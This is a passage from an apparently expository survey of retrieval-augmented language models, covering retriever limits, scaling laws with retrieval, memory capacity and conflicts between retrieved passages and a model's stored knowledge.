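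Retrieving more passages also brings in more false information. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025) presents a fact-checking test whose document collection includes misleading documents. The system retrieved at least one misleading document for 21.3 percent of claims when it retrieved one document per claim, and for 44.8 percent when it retrieved five. Some of these cases are knowledge conflicts, in which the retrieved text supports a different answer from the one stored in the model's weights.

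#### Retriever

Chen and colleagues also changed only the retriever, using the same documents. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, answered 55.9 percent of the questions with BM25 and 70.1 percent with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, went from 14.6 to 35.4 percent. GPT-4.1 reached 93.5 percent when the researchers put all the evidence documents directly into its input. Most of its errors with either retriever were therefore failures to find the evidence.

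A retriever's settings can matter as much as the choice of retriever. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b with BM25 on the same benchmark. BM25 adjusts its scores for document length, which worked badly for these very long documents. Indexing only the first 512 tokens of each document nearly doubled the number of correct answers, even though it removed most of the text from the index.

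#### Query

The query that a system sends to its retriever can be quite different from the question it is trying to answer. GPT-5 wrote its own queries and made about 22 searches per question. Each search returned five documents, so it received at most about 109 documents per question, which included 79 percent of the evidence. When Chen and colleagues used the full question as the query, the top 100 documents from the same retriever included 47.7 percent of the evidence. BrowseComp questions combine many clues, so searching for one clue at a time works better than searching for all of them at once.

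Irrelevant detail in a question can mislead a retriever. The questions in the Minecraft test begin with a short scene, such as a player riding a horse across a plain. For 71.3 percent of the unanswerable questions, the five retrieved passages included at least one passage used to write the scene, which had nothing to do with the missing fact. Correcting a query can also make results worse. *QE-RAG* (2025), a test of queries with typing errors, found that results were considerably worse when a language model corrected the query directly, because the model changed too much.

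#### Budget

The gpt-oss models have low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B as the retriever, gpt-oss-20b made about 2 searches per question at the low setting and 24 at the high one, and its accuracy rose from 13.4 to 34.6 percent. Most of that gain came between low and medium. At medium, the model made 14 searches per question and reached 29.9 percent.

Accuracy also depends on how much of each document the model can read. To save money, Chen and colleagues showed the models only the first 512 tokens of each document. For 13.5 percent of the questions, none of the documents containing the answer had it in those tokens, so a model could retrieve the right document and still not receive the answer. When GPT-4.1 could open whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4 to 43.6 percent.

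More searching does not always help. Thakur and colleagues let models that judged the first five passages insufficient request up to two more rounds of retrieval. Average accuracy on the answerable questions rose by less than a percentage point, to 69.3 percent. The first retrieval had already found the right passage for 91 percent of these questions, so further searches could add little. On the unanswerable questions, the share of correct refusals fell from 56.4 to 46.4 percent. One model had correctly declined a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after further searches it answered with information about a different one, the Magma Cube.

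How a system organizes its searches can matter more as the document collection grows. *CORE* (2026) compares search procedures for the same models. With GPT-5.4, its procedure beat a rival procedure by 3.5 percentage points on the original BrowseComp-Plus documents and by 12.3 points on a collection of 553 million documents.

### Documents that a retriever cannot reach

Some documents are hard to find whatever the user asks. Researchers in information retrieval call a document highly retrievable if many different queries bring it near the top of the results. A document with low retrievability adds little to a system's coverage, even if it is the only one that contains a certain fact.

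In the extreme case, some documents never rank first, whatever the query. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) calls these hidden documents. Suppose that each vector is a single number and that three documents have the vectors 1, 2 and 3. The retriever scores each document by multiplying its vector by the query's, so a positive query ranks the third document first, a negative query ranks the first document first, and no query ranks the second document first. Many systems avoid this by scaling all vectors to the same length, since a query with the same vector as a document then gives that document the highest score, but a real question may never produce that vector.

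Even with vectors of equal length, a retriever may be unable to return every possible combination of documents. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a limit for systems that represent each document by a single vector. Suppose that a collection has n documents and that for every set of k documents there should be a query that ranks those k above all the others. The lowest score in the set must exceed the highest score outside it by at least 2γ, where γ is a safety margin. If each vector has d numbers, then:

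C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose a set of k documents from n. In the proof, each query is a point in d-dimensional space. Each set needs its own query, and the queries for two different sets must be at least 2γ apart, because closer queries would rank the documents too similarly. Balls of radius γ around these queries therefore don't overlap. All the queries have length 1, so the balls fit inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ. The volume of a ball is proportional to the d-th power of its radius, so the larger ball has room for at most ((1 + γ)/γ)ᵈ of the smaller ones, which is the right side of the formula.

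With γ at 0.1 and a million documents, vectors need at least 12 numbers to return any pair, 425 to return any set of 100, and 3,296 to return any set of 1,000. Web search systems typically use vectors with fewer than 1,000 numbers, so the limit is an obstacle for questions that need long lists of documents, such as all the novels that meet some unusual condition. It hardly matters for questions with one or two relevant passages, because returning any pair from even a billion documents would require only 17 numbers.

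These figures are minimums, and practical systems need more. When Weller and colleagues had a program adjust the vectors directly, with no text to represent, each vector needed more than 18 numbers to handle every pair from 100 documents, while the formula gives a minimum of 4.

The researchers then built a simple test called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short documents that list what imaginary people like, and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes apples?", each with two correct documents. The best vector models struggled to include even 20 percent of the correct documents in their top 100 results. They also failed to solve a version with only 46 documents. The formula can't explain that failure, since directly adjusted vectors with 12 numbers were enough for the small version and the models' vectors had up to 4,096. The failure more likely comes from how the models turn text into vectors.

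BM25 scored almost perfectly on LIMIT because the questions used the same words as the documents. When the researchers replaced the words in the small version's documents with synonyms, BM25's score fell by almost 90 percent, below those of most vector models. Many systems combine BM25 with vector search, as Thakur and colleagues did. A language model can also compare documents with a question directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro received all 46 documents from the small version at once and answered all 1,000 questions correctly, but this method is too slow and expensive for large collections.

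### When the model writes the queries

If a system uses the user's question as its query, it retrieves the same passages whichever model writes the answer, so retrieval coverage is the same too. A better model may use the passages better, but when the passages are good, the choice of model can matter very little. *RAGStress* (2026) tested five models on 700 multiple-choice exam questions and found that accurate passages reduced the difference between the best and worst models from 44 percentage points to 1.4.

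A search agent writes its own queries and decides when to stop, so its coverage depends on its weights. Chen and colleagues gave several models the same documents and the same retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-8B:

| Model | Searches per question | Evidence found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.7 | 79.0% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 24.0 | 73.2% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 10.2 | 50.8% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.7 | 36.9% | 35.4% |
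| Qwen3-32B | 0.9 | 7.8% | 10.4% |

Qwen3-32B searched less than once per question on average, although it was instructed to use the search tool. Most of its disadvantage came from searching too little. When given all the evidence documents, it answered 83.3 percent of the questions, only about ten points fewer than GPT-4.1 in the same test.

Knowledge in the weights can help an agent search, for instance by suggesting a name to look up, and sometimes the agent's query already contains the answer. Outdated knowledge can keep the agent from searching, as in the Starmer example. Replacing the model can therefore change both the closed-book boundary and the retrieval coverage, so researchers have to measure both again for each new model.

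## How much retrieval adds to what training stored

A retrieved page can supply a fact that was missing from the training data, as the page naming Burnham does for the model with the December 2025 cutoff. It can also repeat a fact from the training data that the model stored poorly or can't recall when asked directly. Outsiders usually can't tell which has happened, because few developers publish their training data. Researchers can find out by training models themselves and choosing which documents go into training and which into the retrieval collection.

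### Held-out and reused documents

For *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues trained models of six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion weights, on up to 100 billion tokens of DCLM, a large collection of web text. A retriever then gave each model the five best matches from a document store. The stores varied in size up to 20 billion tokens. Some contained pages held out of training, and others reused pages from the model's own training data. The main measure was the model's perplexity on the correct answer, which falls as that answer becomes more probable.

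The researchers call the improvement from reused pages the access benefit, and any further improvement from held-out pages the novelty premium. For models with 728 million weights or more, the access benefit made up 72 to 92 percent of the total improvement from held-out pages. Most of the gain therefore came from having relevant text in the input, whether or not the model had already trained on it. The novelty premium was largest for models with little training and close to zero for models with the most training text per weight.

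But the held-out pages came from the same collection as the training pages, and web pages repeat one another. A held-out page about the moon landings probably contains few facts missing from the training pages, and fewer still as the training set grows. By contrast, no page from before the cutoff could have reported Burnham's appointment. The novelty premium in this experiment is therefore a poor guide to what retrieval adds for recent events. The test in which Lewis and colleagues swapped old and new copies of Wikipedia is a better guide, and most of the answers in that test depended on which copy the model searched.

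### The scaling law

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training text. Singh and colleagues added a term for retrieval. In simpler letters than theirs, the formula is:

error = A/Nᵃ + B/Tᵇ + E − C × log(1 + hS) / (Nᵘ × rᵛ)

N is the number of weights, T the number of training tokens and S the number of tokens in the document store, all in billions. The other letters, apart from r, are constants that the researchers fitted separately for each of nine question sets.

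The first three terms describe the model without retrieval. A/Nᵃ is the part of the error that shrinks as the model grows, and B/Tᵇ is the part that shrinks with more training text. E is the error that would remain however large the model and its training text became.

The last term is the gain from retrieval, which is zero when the store is empty. C sets its overall size. If u is positive, Nᵘ makes the gain smaller for larger models. If v is positive, rᵛ makes it smaller for models with more training for their size, where r is the number of training tokens per weight, divided by ten. Both exponents were positive on seven of the nine question sets. On Natural Questions, u was about 0.60 and v about 0.26. With the same store and the same training per weight, a model a tenth the size would gain about four times as much (10 to the power of 0.60). A model of the same size with a tenth of the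 training would gain 1.8 times as much.

The logarithm makes the gain grow quickly at first and then slowly. The best fit put h at the highest value the researchers allowed, one million. At that value, log(1 + hS) is 13.8 for a store of one billion tokens and 16.8 for 20 billion, so twenty times as much text increases the gain by only 22 percent. The measured gain leveled off even sooner. A store with one token per weight, such as 3 billion tokens for the largest model, gave a median of 91 percent of the largest gain observed. A random sample of the web that size probably has something on most of the topics in these tests.

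The formula predicted measurements left out of the fit with an average error of 6.3 percent. A version in which retrieval helped every model equally had an error of 7.0 percent, and one with no retrieval term had 9.2 percent. Letting the gain from retrieval vary by model therefore improved the predictions only slightly. The formula also extrapolated well to the 3-billion-weight model when fitted to the smaller ones, but it extrapolated badly to the smallest model, with an error of 33 percent.

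The researchers used the fits to estimate how many training tokens one stored token could replace. On Natural Questions, it replaced about 0.2 training tokens in models trained on one token per weight, 2.7 in models trained on ten and 13.6 in models trained on a hundred. Across the question sets, storing a token became more efficient than training on it at around five training tokens per weight. The number of training tokens replaced can rise even if retrieval doesn't help well-trained models more in absolute terms, because further training improves these models so little that it takes many tokens to match even a small gain from retrieval.

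### Likelihood and accuracy

Singh and colleagues fitted the same formula to the share of wrong answers on six multiple-choice tests, and both exponents were negative on all six. By this measure, retrieval helped larger models and those with more training the most. On five of the six tests, this was the opposite of the pattern for perplexity.

A passage on the right topic can make several answers more probable at once, including wrong ones. Suppose that a small model assigns a probability of 0.001 to the correct option and 0.002 to a wrong one, and that a passage raises both tenfold. The correct answer is now ten times as likely, but the model still picks the wrong one. A larger model might start with 0.20 for the correct option and 0.25 for the wrong one. If the passage raises the first to 0.30 and leaves the second alone, the likelihood of the correct answer rises by only half, but the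 model now gets the question right. (These figures are invented.)

The researchers also used a measure between the two, rescaling the probabilities of the options to add up to 1 and scoring the result before choosing an answer. On five of the six tests, this measure followed the same pattern as accuracy. The reversal therefore appears as soon as the correct answer is scored relative to the other options. Larger models are probably better at identifying which answer a passage supports, though the experiment did not test this directly.

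The researchers could not fit the law to accuracy on Natural Questions and SimpleQA, the sets that most resemble what people type into a search engine, because accuracy on them hardly varied. All the accuracy results come from multiple-choice questions.

The retrieval was also basic, with one retriever that always returned five passages. These were often on the right topic but didn't contain the answer. When the researchers added the correct answer to the query to imitate a much better retriever, results improved on SimpleQA but hardly changed on school mathematics problems. The network that turned passages into vectors had 8 billion weights, more than any model in the study. Building the largest store took almost 12 times as much computation as training the 30-million-weight model.

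### Larger models searching their own training data

In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) trained five larger models, the largest on 1.6 trillion tokens, and let each search the datasets its training text came from. The main test was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on dozens of school, university and professional subjects.

| Weights | Score without retrieval | Score with retrieval | Compute multiplier |
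|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.3 |
| 12.6 billion | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.2 |
| 23.3 billion | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.7 |
| 36.8 billion | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.2 |
| 77.8 billion | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.9 |

The compute multiplier is how many times as much training computation a model would need to reach the same score without retrieval. The researchers read it off a curve fitted to the scores without retrieval. For the largest model, they had to extend that curve well beyond their data.

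The datasets included some text that the models, particularly the smaller ones, had not trained on. When the researchers restricted the smallest model to retrieving only text from its training, it still scored 58.6 percent, keeping 83 percent of the gain. That share is within the range that Singh and colleagues found for reused text, though they measured perplexity. The gain also did not depend on finding the exam questions in the datasets, since removing every document that shared a run of 16 tokens with a question made little difference to the MMLU results.

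The two studies' results seem to conflict on how model size affects the gain from retrieval, but they cover different sizes. Retrieval added 11.9 points to the smallest of Fang and colleagues' models, which had 6.4 billion weights, and 5.5 to the largest. In the other study, accuracy gains grew with size, but the largest model had 3 billion weights. The benefit may rise as models become able to use the retrieved passages, then fall as they learn more of the answers in training. This is only a guess, because the studies also used different documents, retrievers and tests.

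For rare facts, the contents of the store matter a great deal. Fang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 Meta model, on SimpleQA. It answered 1.5 percent of the questions correctly without retrieval and 74.0 percent with it. Meta has not published the model's training data, but they think it probably overlaps substantially with the store. When the store held only a widely used 2023 copy of Wikipedia, the score was 55.4 percent. A June 2025 copy raised it to 59.1 percent, and a copy from the same month that preserved more of the tables and information boxes raised it to 69.0 percent. Many of the missing answers were on pages already in the store, in parts that the usual software had dropped.

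Retrieval may help in ways other than supplying facts. The average compute multiplier on MMLU was 6.2 for science and technology and 2.5 for the humanities, although one might expect the reverse if the passages served only as a memory. Fang and colleagues suggest that the longer input may also let the model do more computation, much as meaningless filler helped a model in the reasoning experiments described earlier.

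### How many facts fit in the weights

Perhaps models gain so much from retrieving text they have already trained on because their weights have no room for more. Researchers measure this capacity in bits. Choosing among n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits, so choosing between two takes one bit.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on artificial facts and found that the models could store 2 bits per weight. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random data, which has no patterns to learn and can only be memorized. They estimated that GPT-style models can store 3.6 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data test with its own small models and got 0.78 bits per weight. The estimates depend on the design and training of the models. A measured maximum shows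 only that a model can store at least that much.

A date of birth in a 46-year period is one of about 16,800 possibilities, so it takes log₂ 16,800, or about 14 bits. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights can store 14 billion bits, enough for a billion birth dates. The estimate of 3.6 bits gives 1.8 billion dates and the estimate of 0.78 gives about 390 million. (This ignores the space needed for the names.)

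That is much more than the facts in an encyclopedia would need. In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract 54.6 million facts about named people, places and things from a Wikipedia corpus. Even at a generous 50 bits each, these facts would fill less than a fifth of the 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li similarly estimated that a model of this size could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks. Yet Llama 3.1 8B answered only 29.4 percent of the questions about obscure subjects in the PopQA test.

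So a shortage of space can't be the main reason that models of this size lack so many Wikipedia facts. A more likely reason is that the facts are repeated too rarely in training. Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that a model may not learn a fact properly if it appears fewer than a few hundred times in training. Most obscure facts appear far less often than that, but retrieval needs only one copy of a fact in the text it searches.

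Facts also share a model's limited capacity with everything else it learns. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models memorized fewer facts when they learned abstract skills at the same time. They also seemed to store a fact that followed from two others as if it were unrelated to them, which wastes space. Capacity does become a problem for very large collections of facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorizing all of Wikidata's facts would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data.

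### A theorem about memory and lookup

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, proved that the weights limit how many facts a model can memorize, but not how many it can look up. Their facts have three parts: a name, an attribute such as birthplace, and a value. For memorized facts, the theorem is:

N ≥ (M / b) × (log₂ V₁ + log₂ V₂ + …)

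N is now the plain number of weights, b is the number of bits in each, and M is the number of people. V₁ is the number of possible values for the first attribute, V₂ for the second, and so on.

The proof is a counting argument. A model with N weights of b bits each has at most 2ᵇᴺ possible settings. Each person can have any of V₁ × V₂ × … combinations of values, so there are (V₁ × V₂ × …)ᴹ possible databases. Each database needs its own setting, because a model with a given setting gives only one set of answers. There must therefore be at least as many settings as databases, and taking logarithms gives the formula.

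Each person in the researchers' test data had one of 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations, which comes to about 31 bits per person. Storing these details for a million people would require at least 2 million 16-bit weights, or almost 16 million at the more realistic rate of 2 bits stored per weight.

The theorem requires perfect recall of any database, even a completely random one. Real facts are related, so they take less space. When the researchers gave members of the same family the same birthplace, address and occupation, smaller models were enough. But the number of weights still has to grow in proportion to the remaining information.

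For lookup, Houliston and colleagues showed how to construct a small network that can answer from any database of this kind. It identifies the attribute from the wording of the question, writes a lookup command, copies the name into it, and then copies the returned value into its answer. The network needs at most eight transformer blocks, the standard building units of a language model. Its number of weights depends on the number of attributes but not on the number of people, although the database has to grow with every fact.

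This result also depends on strong assumptions. Questions follow fixed templates, and a correctly written lookup always returns the right value. Document search offers no such guarantee, and the limit that Weller and colleagues proved for vector retrievers applies to the retrieval step, which Houliston and colleagues assume works perfectly. The theorem shows only that a suitable network exists, not that training will produce it.

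In small experiments, models that had to memorize facts needed about eight more weights for each additional fact, storing roughly 1 bit per weight. Models with access to a database also memorized small numbers of facts, but above about 1,000 they switched to looking facts up, and the number of weights they needed stopped growing. They could then use databases they had not been trained on.

The researchers also taught up to 50,000 new facts to existing models with as many as 8 billion weights. Memorizing the facts lowered the models' scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, and the smaller models lost more. Learning to look the facts up took fewer than 20 training steps and left the scores almost unchanged.

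### Models trained to leave facts out

Most retrieval systems add documents to a model that has already memorized as much as it could. Zhao and colleagues instead tried to keep facts out of the weights from the start, in what they call a limited-memory language model.

A language model first went through the training text and inserted a database lookup before each fact. The sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769" then contains a request for Napoleon's birth date and the value the database returns, followed by the date as in the original. The training program skipped the returned values when it adjusted the weights, so the model being trained learned to write the request and copy the result but was not trained to predict the value itself. In use, the program pauses the model whenever it writes a request, fetches the value, and then lets it continue.

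The researchers compared a limited-memory model with an ordinary one. Both had 382 million weights and were trained on the same Wikipedia text. FactScore is the share of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supports. In T-REx, the model must supply the missing word in a short factual statement.

| Model | FactScore | T-REx |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| Limited-memory, with database | 31.9% | 58.1% |
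| Limited-memory, without database | 12.8% | 38.5% |

With its database, the small model came close to the 7-billion-weight LLaMA 2, which scored 34.0 and 60.5 percent. Without the database, it scored 13.5 points below the ordinary model on T-REx. The closed-book gap on FactScore was much smaller, but the ordinary model's score on that test was already low. Closed-book tests alone would make the limited-memory model look worse than the ordinary one, even though it is more accurate when it can use its database.

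Zhao and colleagues also tested standard retrieval by putting four Wikipedia articles into the input of a different small model. With retrieval, this model beat a limited-memory model of the same size on T-REx, 75.8 to 58.7 percent, probably because the statements in that test come word for word from Wikipedia. It did worse on biographies and PopQA. The limited-memory design handles only facts that consist of a name, an attribute and a value, and the researchers tested it only on small models. Standard retrieval can also supply explanations and longer arguments, and the two methods can be used together.

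Because the facts are in a database, an operator can correct or delete them without retraining the model. This could help developers withhold information for safety. In a test with invented authors, deleting the entries for some of them removed the facts without affecting the model's other abilities. But deletion can't remove what the model has learned anyway or can guess. The limited-memory model still completed 38.5 percent of the T-REx statements without its database. One item, quoted in the paper's 2025 version, describes Jaideep Sahni, born in 1968, as an Indian "actor", which a model could guess without knowing anything about Sahni.

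## When a retrieved text contradicts what the model learned

The prime minister example is a knowledge conflict in which the model's weights are out of date and the government's page is correct.

Suppose instead that a newer model learned from its training text that Burnham is prime minister, and its retriever fetches a 2025 news article that names Starmer. The model's weights are then correct and the article is out of date. Other pages were never accurate. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) describes how Google's AI search summaries recommended putting glue on pizza in 2024, presumably because the system had retrieved mistaken or satirical pages.

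Retrieved pages can also contradict each other. A search might return both the 2025 article and the government page, and the model's weights may support one of them or neither. The weights can even hold conflicting answers themselves, if the training text contained several. A keynote paper, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), notes that this can make a model uncertain and its answers unstable.

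### Swapping the answer in a passage

In most experiments on knowledge conflict, researchers record a model's answer to a question, ask again with a passage in the input that gives a different answer, and count how often the model gives each one.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created the passages by replacing every mention of the correct answer with another name, usually of the same type. One altered passage stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan, rather than Germany, in April 1917. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, and calculated a memorization ratio:

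memorization ratio = original / (original + substitute)

"Original" is the share of questions for which the model still gave the original answer, and "substitute" is the share for which it gave the swapped-in answer. The ratio excludes all other answers.

The researchers had fine-tuned T5 models of different sizes on Natural Questions. On questions from that training, the ratio rose from under 15 percent for the smallest model (60 million weights) to at least 50 percent for the largest (11 billion). It was also higher in models trained with worse retrieved passages, which fits Guu and colleagues' warning that a model can learn to ignore its documents. Adding altered passages to the training data cut the ratio on these questions from 29.5 to 2.6 percent. A follow-up, *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), found that models relied less on memory as the number of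 altered passages grew.

Swapping one name for another can make a passage incoherent. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a text that calls London the capital of the USA and then mentions the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." The researchers therefore had ChatGPT write new, fluent passages supporting the answer that contradicted what the model had learned. When the input contained only two of these passages, the memorization ratio on PopQA was 8.9 percent for GPT-4 and 3.7 percent for ChatGPT. Much of the earlier resistance to contradictory text probably came from the clumsy passages.

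GPT-4's ratio was 65.4 percent when the input held one passage for each answer, and still 50.3 percent when two passages opposed its original answer and one supported it. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, which seems a little harsh for the case of one passage each, since a separate memory of the answer is a reasonable tiebreaker when two equally convincing pages disagree. The effect of order is harder to defend. The 7-billion-weight LLaMA 2 had a ratio of 33.3 percent when the passage supporting its original answer came first and 82.8 percent when it came second.

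### Confidence and implausible values

Wu and colleagues tested how the size of an error affects whether a model repeats it. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document containing the answer. They then altered the answers by different amounts, multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moving years by up to a century. A name like Bob Green could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface. The test also included the unaltered documents, so a model could not do well by ignoring the documents it was given.

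When GPT-4o's own answer was correct and the document was wrong, it gave the document's answer 60.8 percent of the time. Claude Opus, a 2024 Anthropic model, did so in 31.3 percent of such cases. When only the document was correct, both models used its answer about 90 percent of the time.

The model was less likely to repeat a document's error when the error was larger. GPT-4o repeated a false claim that a man born in Simferopol was born in Sevastopol, but not a claim that he was born in "Simpsonsopolis". A rise of 10 percentage points in the probability of the model's own answer also lowered its chance of following the document, by 1 to 4.5 points depending on the subject. Even at the steepest rate, going from no confidence to complete confidence would lower that chance by only 45 points.

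The researchers used this pattern to choose between the model's answers with and without the document, keeping the one with the higher average token probability. Answers given with a document nearly always had high probabilities, so the method worked better when they ranked answers given with a document separately from those given without one, then compared the ranks. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5 to 75.4 percent, but the rate at which it stayed wrong despite a correct document also rose, from 2.1 to 8.5 percent by their measure.

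### Newer models

The models in those studies are now history. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five later ones on 450 PopQA questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each question came with one sentence stating a substitute answer, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." (The director was Gus Trikonis.)

In one condition, the model received only the sentence and the question. In another, the conversation already contained the model's own answer, and the user presented the sentence as a new source that contradicted it. In the last condition, which used 100 of the questions, the model was told to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows the share of cases in which the model adopted the substitute answer.

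| Model | Sentence alone | After its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

When GPT-5.5 saw only the sentence, it adopted the substitute answer almost as often for famous subjects as for obscure ones. When it had already given its own answer, it adopted the substitute 94.6 percent of the time for the least popular third of subjects and 71.0 percent of the time for the most popular third. But the five models had answered only 40 to 62 percent of the questions correctly without any document, so in many cases they were replacing one wrong answer with another.

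*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested models on 1,827 questions about events before their cutoffs, which they could have learned about, and 1,802 about events after them. For each question, a language model wrote one true, one false and one uninformative passage. The basic prompt warned that the passage might be wrong and asked for the answer the model believed correct. With false passages about the earlier events, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave the false answer 42.7 percent of the time and its o4-mini 33.9 percent, while the other three models did so about 80 percent of the time. For the later events, the rates rose to 92.0 percent for GPT-5.1 and 80.5 percent for o4-mini.

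Another prompt told the models to check whether the passage was trustworthy but still to base the answer mainly on it. For the earlier events, this raised GPT-5.1's rate of false answers to 74.8 percent and o4-mini's to 87.0 percent. GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages fell from 92.3 to 62.5 percent, almost entirely because it declined to answer. A different prompt warned of deliberately misleading passages and gave priority to the model's own knowledge. It restored 546 of the 552 correct answers that GPT-5.1 had lost to false passages under the checking prompt, and hardly changed accuracy with true passages.

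The warning helped less with questions about the later events. When the researchers tried it on o4-mini with about half of those questions, the rate of false answers fell only from 82.3 to 75.2 percent. A model can't use its own knowledge to reject a false report if it has none on the subject.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) found in *Memory vs. Context?* that small differences in wording can decide which answer a model gives. They gave 31 open models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. For Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with an unfinished sentence that began "Of course, the capital of" changed the share of answers from memory by 95 percentage points. Larger models tended to rely more on memory, as in 2021, though the pattern varied between model families. Replacing the bare false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens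 made every model more likely to give the false answer, which supports the result of Xie and colleagues.

The main change since 2021 is that models better follow instructions about which source to use. The leading models switch almost completely between the document and their own knowledge when a prompt tells them which to rely on. Without such an instruction, they still usually repeat a false statement if it is the only evidence in the input. The newest model in these tests is GPT-5.5, which GPT-6 has since succeeded.

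### Persuasion and susceptibility

Counting answers misses smaller effects. A page may raise the probability of "Andy Burnham" from 0.01 to 0.45 without changing the model's answer. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed a measure based on the full set of answer probabilities. The persuasion score of a page for a given question is:

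persuasion = Σ P(answer | question, page) × log₂ [P(answer | question, page) / P(answer | question)]

The sum runs over all possible answers. P(answer | question) here is the average probability of the answer over all the pages that the model might receive, weighted by how likely each page is. It is not the closed-book probability. A score of zero means that the page leaves this average unchanged. The susceptibility score belongs to the question, and therefore to the person or thing it asks about:

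susceptibility = Σ P(page) × persuasion

This is the average persuasion score over the possible pages. In information theory it is called mutual information, and it measures how much the choice of page reveals about the model's answer. With logarithms to base 2, both scores are in bits.

Suppose that a quarter of the possible pages name Burnham and the rest are unrelated to the question. The model gives "Burnham" a probability of 0.9 with a page that names him and 0.1 with an unrelated page, and "Starmer" gets the remainder. (All the figures are invented.) The average probability of "Burnham" is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3, which leaves 0.7 for "Starmer". The persuasion score of a page naming Burnham is then:

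0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.7) ≈ 1.15 bits

The same calculation gives an unrelated page 0.17 bits. Its score is above zero because it is measured against the average over pages, which the Burnham pages have shifted. The question's susceptibility is 0.25 × 1.15 + 0.75 × 0.17, or about 0.41 bits.

Now suppose the question is who was prime minister in 1941. The model gives "Churchill" a probability of 0.99 when the retrieved page is unrelated and 0.95 when the page names someone else. The other name gets the remaining probability in each case. With the same mix of pages, the susceptibility is only about 0.01 bits.

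Du and colleagues calculated the scores for Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. Pages that mentioned the subject of the question were nearly always more persuasive than pages that did not. In the model they examined most closely, answers about subjects that appeared more often in the training data were less susceptible to influence from the page.

The persuasion score measures how much a page changes the probabilities of the model's answers, regardless of direction, so a page that makes the model more certain of its original answer can score as high as one that changes the answer. In the researchers' own check, for only 59 percent of the open question types and 34 percent of the yes-or-no types did pages whose answer the model adopted score significantly higher than pages that left its original answer in place. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025)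 later proposed a targeted score, which measures how far a page moves the probabilities toward a chosen answer.

The 2026 keynote paper used a persuasion score to compare different kinds of facts. Context persuaded models least on facts that change over time or are in dispute, and whether a fact was of this kind predicted resistance better than its subject's popularity did. This is a problem for changing facts, which most need an up-to-date page. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect from how often people had edited a subject's Wikidata entry, but those questions were mostly about facts that stay the same, such as who directed a film.

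### Which source should win

Researchers disagree about what counts as an error. Longpre and colleagues wanted the model to give the substitute answer, because a retrieval system should reflect its documents. Wu and colleagues counted the same behavior as a mistake, because the substitute answer was false.

A system should not always follow the retrieved page, because it would repeat every false one, or always follow its memory, because it would miss changes since its training, such as a new prime minister. Figures from Lai and Huang allow a rough comparison of these two policies. GPT-5.1 could answer 78 percent of the questions about earlier events without a passage, so always following the page would be better only if more than 78 percent of the pages were true. For the later events, no model answered more than 10 percent of the questions from memory, so following the page would be better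 even if most pages were false.

Weighing the retrieved passage against memory can be more accurate than always following one or the other. With the basic prompt, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 92 percent of the questions about earlier events when given a true passage and at least 52 percent when given a false one. If four in five passages were true, it would answer at least 84 percent correctly, compared with 80 percent for always following the passage and 78 percent for always following memory.

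Probability theory offers a general rule for the weighing:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(page names Burnham | Burnham is prime minister) / P(page names Burnham | someone else is)

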